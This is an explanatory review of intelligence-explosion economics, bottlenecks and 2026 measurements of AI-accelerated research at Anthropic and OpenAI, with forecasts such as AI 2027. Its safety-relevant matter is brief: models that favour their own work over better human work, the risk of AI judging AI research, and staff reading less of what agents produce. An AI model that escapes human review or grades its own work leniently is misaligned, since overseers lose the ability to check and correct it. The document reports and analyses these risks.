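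The chip loops are slow, so most analysts ask whether better software alone could cause an explosion while the stock of chips stays the same. Even then, the AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do what a researcher does in a working day. That would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though the team allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computation than today's systems, which may be wrong. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. If so, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand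 people.

### The standard model

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with imaginary AI researchers that write papers. At the start, one AI writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI has become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling in efficiency takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 8 months, however many doublings there are. But if every doubling needs three times as many papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of AIs also doubles each time.

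Economists write the same idea as an equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = k L^m A^(1−b)

A is the quality of the technology, in this case AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent m accounts for duplicated effort. If m is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If m is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent b accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If b is positive and the number of human researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate falls as the technology improves.

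AI changes this because better software creates more researchers. Suppose that A measures how much research an AI can do with a given amount of compute, and that a company has a fixed amount of compute, C. The supply of AI labour is then L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = k (CA)^m A^(1−b) = k C^m A^(1+m−b)

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k C^m A^(m−b). If m is larger than b, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth is exponential, with every doubling taking the same time. If m is smaller, progress slows down. Equivalently, progress accelerates when the returns to research effort, r = m/b, are above 1.

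Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio m/b, as here, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + m − b. Both equal 1 when m = b, but otherwise they usually differ. With m = 0.6 and b = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

In that example, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the last. Ten doublings take about 7.5 times as long as the first, compared with 10 times at a constant growth rate. With m = 0.4 and the same b, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last, and ten take about 14 times as long as the first. A small difference in m therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the two paths stay fairly close for quite a while.

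A self-improvement loop that slows down over time could still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. With r = 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference m − b determines how quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster in about 17 months if software improvements start by doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months, as they do today. They use m = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields. But Jones's model normally requires m to be at most 1, and a value of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce would make progress 2.6 times as fast. With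 the same ratio r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if m is 1 and about 37 months if m is 0.6. All three times are short, but the shortest assumes that additional researchers make each other more productive.

In the model, a larger number of researchers can also make up for lower ability. Ord observes that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's example is that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, more copies of a mediocre AI researcher may add little, but a more capable AI could add more than the model predicts, so this flaw doesn't favour either side.

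### Why growth would probably level off

Taken literally, the equation implies infinite progress in a finite time whenever r is above 1. In the example with m = 0.6, infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. On a graph, A would have a vertical asymptote, rising without limit as it neared a particular date. Nobody expects this in reality, and Ord argues that even mathematically it is less likely than the equation suggests.

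The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new model can't help with research until someone has trained it. If each generation takes three months, there can be only four in a year, and four finite improvements add up to a finite improvement, however large each one is. A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the time per generation would have to fall towards zero.

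The time each turn of the loop takes also has to fall fast enough. In computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers run on chips that they themselves make faster. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the total approaches four years. But if the turns took 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote. The improvements can be small, and can even shrink, provided that they add up without limit and the turns get short fast enough.

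Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, because experiments and training take some time however clever the researcher is. He therefore expects an explosion, if it happens, to pass through four phases:

- Phase 0: Human researchers drive steady exponential progress.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and shortens each turn of the loop, so the growth rate climbs.
- Phase 2: The turns can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
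- Phase 3: AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

Phase 2 assumes that each turn improves AI by a constant percentage. If the improvements shrink, growth will be slower. Ord lists six ceilings that could cause the levelling off:

- Intelligence itself has limits. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments and couldn't predict a chaotic system such as the weather far ahead.
- Energy and materials are limited, since the solar system has only one star.
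- The best possible silicon chip may be far from the best possible computer.
- The best possible neural network may be far from the best possible program.
- Training data may lack the information needed for some skills.
- The first AI in the chain may have some flaw or limitation that stops progress earlier.

An explosion could therefore end well short of an all-knowing machine, and two explosions could end at different levels. But a limit is reassuring only if it is low, and Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that humans are close to the maximum. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used almost 100 times as many. If that estimate of the brain is roughly right, training methods could become far more efficient before they matched human learning.

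Ord's argument also implies that watching an explosion begin would not be enough to tell whether growth was heading to infinity. Monthly growth might rise from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, but many curves that never reach infinity begin the same way. The distinction hardly matters for society, because a long phase 2 could be dangerous even without an asymptote.

### Diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues describe four frictions that could slow or stop the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. Diminishing returns affect nearly every science. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so maintaining the same rate of progress takes more and more people. Whether AI could overcome this depends on whether the automated workforce would grow faster than the problems get harder.

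To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of researchers grew. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this in 2025 for three fields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The table compares some of the published estimates, with intervals of 90 or 95 per cent:

| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
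| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI systems, mainly the compute needed to run them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above it. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4. That puts r barely above 1, and a small error in either number could put it below.

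The true value may be lower than the historical estimates. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Some advances work well only at large scale, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would lose larger experiments as a source of new ideas. The true value could instead be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who publish papers, a crude method that could push the estimate in either direction.

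Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was between 1 and 4 after they added improvements made after pretraining and new abilities that the efficiency figures miss. Holding hardware fixed reduced it to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are mostly judgement, and the resulting range is wide enough that progress could either fizzle out or accelerate explosively. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software nears the limits of what the hardware can do.

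### Compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes compute. If a million automated researchers share the chips that a thousand people once used, most of them may spend their time waiting. How much this matters depends on how easily good thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how far companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs can replace each other fairly easily. If it is below 1, a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

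Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labor can replace compute (the elasticity of substitution) from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more compute per employee. The simplest model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that a lot of extra thinking could make up for a lack of compute.

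In their other model, experiments must grow along with the largest models to stay useful. It counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, rather than its raw compute. More efficient software doesn't raise that number if developers also use the efficiency to build a larger frontier model. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

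The data are too limited to show which model is right. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. With a different method of calculating compute prices, the optimistic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, it could distort both models' estimates.

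Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by arguing that researchers can learn a lot about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop experiments as soon as the result is clear, or work on agent software, which needs less compute. This reply is plausible for ideas that work the same way at every scale, but weaker for ideas that help only in very large models. Nobody knows how much future progress will depend on ideas of the second kind.

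The supply of computing power would probably grow as AI improved, because companies spend the money they earn from better AI on more chips, which they use to improve AI further. This would ease the computing bottleneck, but only as fast as factories could make the chips and power stations could supply the electricity. A lack of data could also limit progress, especially in fields where answers are hard to check.

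### Tasks that are hard to automate

If people still have to do 5 per cent of the work in a research project at their usual speed, the project can get at most 20 times faster, even if AI does the other 95 per cent instantly. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which tasks that don't improve take up a growing share of the total cost as other tasks become cheaper. In AI research, the remaining work might include choosing which questions are worth asking. People could move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, but any that can't be divided among more people would still limit the project's speed.

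Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek studied this problem in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (July 2026). As Chan and colleagues summarise the result, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite the bottlenecks. Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration may be strong enough together, because software progress helps chip research and better chips help software research. Davidson and colleagues test for this with a table of how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other. The table's dominant eigenvalue is a single number that measures how strongly all the loops together amplify an improvement, and growth accelerates if it is above 1. The result does not show that the conditions for an explosion hold, and nobody has good data on which research tasks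 will stay hard to automate.

Tadepalli tried to fill this gap with data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and to become efficient enough to supply more labour for the tasks it already does. Without more efficiency, a fixed number of chips spreads its work across more tasks. He expresses each requirement as a number that must be above 1, and gets 3.45 for the takeover of human tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs to allow for uncertainty, both requirements held in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects how widely the published estimates vary.

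On these numbers, efficiency is more likely to slow progress than the tasks that only people can do. But Tadepalli judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and research judgement may be hard for other reasons. A researcher may need twenty years of experience to be able to reject a bad idea in five minutes. His model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't rule out that these would stop an explosion.

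Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", an outcome between a fizzle and an explosion. AI may greatly speed up some parts of AI research, such as making programs run faster on existing chips, and do little for others. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Progress would be fast until the easy gains ran out, then slow until AI could help with the rest. They roughly estimate that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it has been getting stronger. Each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent, but since the arrival of coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9 per cent.

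### Slow training runs

A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every generation needs one, the researchers will have to wait for it even if they have thousands of good ideas. Ord's minimum generation time would then be months, and phase 1 would end early.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer could make the next run three times shorter and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each is 25 per cent shorter, they would fit into 8 months.

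This arithmetic relies on training runs getting shorter forever, which Ord thinks unlikely. Eventually, a run would be so short that moving data between chips or checking the result took most of the time. But the reply can hold even if the shortening eventually stops. Ten runs that each take 25 per cent less time than the last would fit into about seven and a half months, with the final one lasting less than five days. Developers can also improve a finished model through further training without starting again. In a separate analysis, Davidson estimated that training time would make the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI between one and three times as long. That would slow the process without stopping it, which could give people valuable time to react.

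Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, taking compute and training time into account. This forecast assumes that AI can already do all AI research, that hardware stays fixed and that people don't intervene. They were reluctant to give a number because they didn't want readers to rely on it too much.

### Chollet, Thorstad and the slowness of the physical world

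Some critics reject the idea that intelligence is a quantity a machine can keep increasing. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive long at the bottom of the sea. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, and that no individual brain could design a greater intelligence alone. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. But in Chollet's view it advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

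The standard model gives a partial answer, because better AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, whereas discoveries in physics don't create more physicists. An AI laboratory with millions of copies that share tools and results would also resemble a small civilisation more than a single brain. But Chollet's point about environments still has force. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving AI software but doesn't improve as much at other economically valuable work. Such a system would satisfy part of premise 2 but give much less support to premise 4.

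In his 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence. He expects progress to slow as new ideas become harder to find and as bottlenecks and physical limits take effect. He notes, for example, that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s.

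Chip research got much harder, but chips improved so quickly that the returns were still high. Eth and Davidson report an estimate of about 7 for r in computer hardware, and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, although both may be too high. So r can be above 1 even when new ideas become harder to find. However, the chip industry also needed ever more expensive factories, so its history doesn't show what extra researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of equipment.

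Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear growth in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. If a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, so the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it is also a problem for his opponents. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, a claim that intelligence will grow faster and faster is hard to state precisely, let alone test.

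Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is reasonable for the largest claims, such as that a machine could quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than any person. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI could make ten years of progress in one, which would need a much shorter period of acceleration.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes the more specific objection that intelligence can't speed up the physical world. In his simulations, agents test hypotheses one after another, and a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which to test next. An agent that knowingly picks the best hypothesis 90 per cent of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 per cent of the time. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took about 95 times as long when each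 test was 100 times slower.

The result depends partly on how Luuk set up the simulation, since his agents can't invent a faster test or learn more from the same one. In practice, a clever biologist can sometimes replace a year of fieldwork with a week in the laboratory. Luuk also accepts that the limit largely doesn't apply to purely digital work, and most AI research is digital. Slow experiments are therefore a better reason to doubt that AI would rapidly transform medicine or manufacturing than to doubt that it could rapidly improve its own software.

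## How close self-improving AI is: measurements and forecasts

AI already does much of the routine work of AI research, and the most thorough outside study estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. No company has reported a system that can run a research programme without people. Most disagreement about dates is about how long it will take AI to progress from doing routine work to running a whole programme on its own.

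### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI has taken over more of the programming than of any other part of AI development. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers now mostly direct and check Claude's work, and Anthropic reports that checking has become a bottleneck.

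Anthropic also gives every new model the same program, which trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program was, and engineers have presumably removed most of the easy waste from the code for a major training run, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

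Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had just made an unproductive choice, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

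That test favours the models because every human choice in it was poor. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If those two figures held for all research decisions, the judge would prefer the models' suggestions more than half the time only if people chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The models are therefore useful as a second opinion when a project is going wrong, but the test gives little reason to let them choose every step.

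Anthropic let its AI agents choose nearly all the steps in a project on how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

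In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which rates its research and development tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", which means it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of the work, it did at least large parts of the task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for producing such figures and that it is risky to let AI systems evaluate AI's work.

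OpenAI measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours as one agent-workday. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work. But running time doesn't measure output, since an agent may finish a week's work in eight hours or spend all eight on a mistake.

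OpenAI's agents still needed a lot of help. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown significantly.

Researchers can change how they work quickly when a better model arrives. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agent computing, valued at the prices customers pay. It stayed near $150 until July, then rose within about a month to more than $600 by mid-August. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

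### How much faster research goes

Anthropic's own figures, a calculation by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, and METR's later study of the company give gains of between about 2 and 12 times. They differ so much largely because they measure different things:

| What the figure measures | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model | October 2026 | 12 times |
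| Code added per engineer | Spring 2026 | 8 times |
| Staff's estimates of their own output with Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 4 times |
| Useful output per researcher, as estimated by Kwa | Spring 2026 | 2.5 times |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve | Year to October 2026 | 1.9 times |

Kwa began with the increase in code. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code doesn't produce eight times as much research. In the simplest economic model,

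U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the increase in their useful output if AI helps with nothing else. If they spent half their time on coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa then varied how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, and the answer stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

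Counting lines of code can overstate the gain, because AI may use more lines than a person for the same task. In an early trial by METR, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. AI also makes it easy to write programs of little value, such as a diagram of every task in a small project. But line counts can also understate the gain. An engineer who replaces a thousand lines with a hundred better ones appears to have done very little, and Kwa's formula leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or writing. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

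Progress depends on compute as well as labour, so a company whose researchers get 2.8 times as much done won't necessarily progress 2.8 times as fast. Kwa cites a rough formula in which the pace of progress is multiplied by the gain in labour raised to the power 0.55, so a 2.8-fold gain would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace under this formula.

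People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. With AI, returning developers worked 18 per cent faster and new recruits 4 per cent faster. METR thinks the true gain is larger, because the developers who benefit most probably stayed away, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

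METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and concluded that the results were of little use for judging risk. The figure of 12 in the table comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it is double what staff had estimated a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence too, because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

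The best outside evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined unreleased models' scores. They compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025 on an index of many benchmarks. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

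METR cautions that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Some of the speed-up may also have come from people. Mythos Preview was a large jump in ability, but in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research and not to AI assistance.

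Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who reached many of the same conclusions as METR, defended the decision in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

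### Time horizons, research judgement and real work

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, an estimate of the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. The time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

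A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace an employee for 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the horizon for 80 per cent reliability is always much shorter, and that METR chose software because success is easy to define. The measure can also understate progress. Mythos Preview was near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so a much better model might have scored about the same.

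Forecasts based on this trend depend heavily on the first year of data included. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a doubling time of three months from the data for 2025 alone and four months from the data for 2024 and 2025. Over two years, the faster rate gives a 256-fold increase and the slower one 64-fold.

Other measures also show faster progress, though self-improvement isn't the only possible explanation. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can therefore speed up progress for a while even if AI contributes little to the research.

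Revenue shows whether customers find the models useful. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen as Anthropic's share of the total increased, even if neither company's own growth rate had.

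Jaffe and Sherburn tested research judgement more directly in *TasteVal* (October 2026). They gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models chose the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with its experimental compute as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is strong evidence that models can have good research taste. However, the test covered only eight tasks, and people had already decided that those questions were worth answering.

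Epoch AI's own work was much harder for AI. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch tested six recent models on tasks from its research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a particular problem for self-improvement, because a laboratory that let such models judge their own research might keep the wrong results.

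The same study shows that benchmark scores can be a poor measure of practical usefulness. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's real tasks. Developers can train models for the kind of question that appears in benchmarks, and real work often has no known correct answer to grade against.

AI seems to have less trouble with long tasks than with vague ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test of large programming projects. In the test, an AI worked on one task for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. The best model solved 56 per cent of the tasks.

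### How far the gains fall short of runaway growth

Even a doubling in the pace of progress doesn't prove that the process now sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on Epoch's index still adds only 9 per cent to research productivity, less than the 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining progress. If those percentages compound, a ten-point gain makes researchers about 2.4 times as productive, instead of the required 4 times or so.

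This shortfall is not very reassuring, because it depends on productivity estimates that range from 2 to 12 times for a single company. The feedback could also get stronger as AI takes over more kinds of work. METR saw no evidence of limits in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic within twelve months. But it had changed its mind about the possible limits several times during the study and was not confident in that conclusion.

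Anthropic's experience suggests that human attention could be one such limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even staff outside the technical teams would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The company can remove this limit by having staff read less, but they would then know less about what the agents were doing.

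Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of its research as a warning sign. In a public report in August, it said that AI had made its research much faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used a private version of the report to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, although Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

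### Forecast dates

People who give dates for "self-improving AI" often have different events in mind. According to Axios, Jack Clark gave a chance of more than 60 per cent that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an AI researcher that works under human supervision, so the company could meet it without reaching full self-improvement. The "research intern" that OpenAI says it already has does well-defined tasks under human direction, which is a much easier standard than "intern" may suggest.

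Some forecasters extrapolate the trend in automation. Benjamin Todd estimated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His calculation appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The forecast depends on the assumed growth curve. The share of work that AI leads rose from about 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. On a straight line, it would reach 51 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent about a year later. On an S-shaped curve, where the odds multiply by the same factor every six months, it would already be about 92 per cent in February 2027. Two data points are too few to tell which curve is right, or whether the last few per cent will take much longer than all the rest. Even at 100 per cent, people would still supervise the work, because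 AI leads a task at level 4 and works alone only at level 5.

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company automates programming in early 2027, uses its AI to speed up research, and has a superintelligent system by about the end of the year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented this as one plausible path, and some already expected it to take longer. In late 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In 2026 they moved their dates earlier.

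METR's study provides evidence about those early gains. The blogger thezvi, who thinks that building such systems soon would probably end very badly, argues that progress is now several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The comparison is inexact because the scenario's speed-ups count only AI's help in finding better algorithms, while METR's main figure also includes faster improvement from other causes. Being ahead in late 2026 also doesn't confirm the scenario's next stage, in which AI takes over the remaining human work within a few months.

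Many experts have expected a much longer wait. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave an even chance that AI would do everything better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. The answers also depended heavily on the question, because respondents in 2023 put the date at 2116 when asked about fully automating every occupation instead of every task. The two questions should have had similar answers, so these surveys show that few experts expected full automation soon but are a poor guide to the exact year.

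Those who expect slow progress usually argue that AI lacks information about the world. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the need for real-world data will limit how fast AI can improve, since a model can reason perfectly from a false assumption and make no progress. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that makes training data for automating software work, agrees that people can't deduce much of the world's detail and have to observe it. Tom Davidson is less sure that this applies to AI research, where a laboratory produces the relevant data itself.

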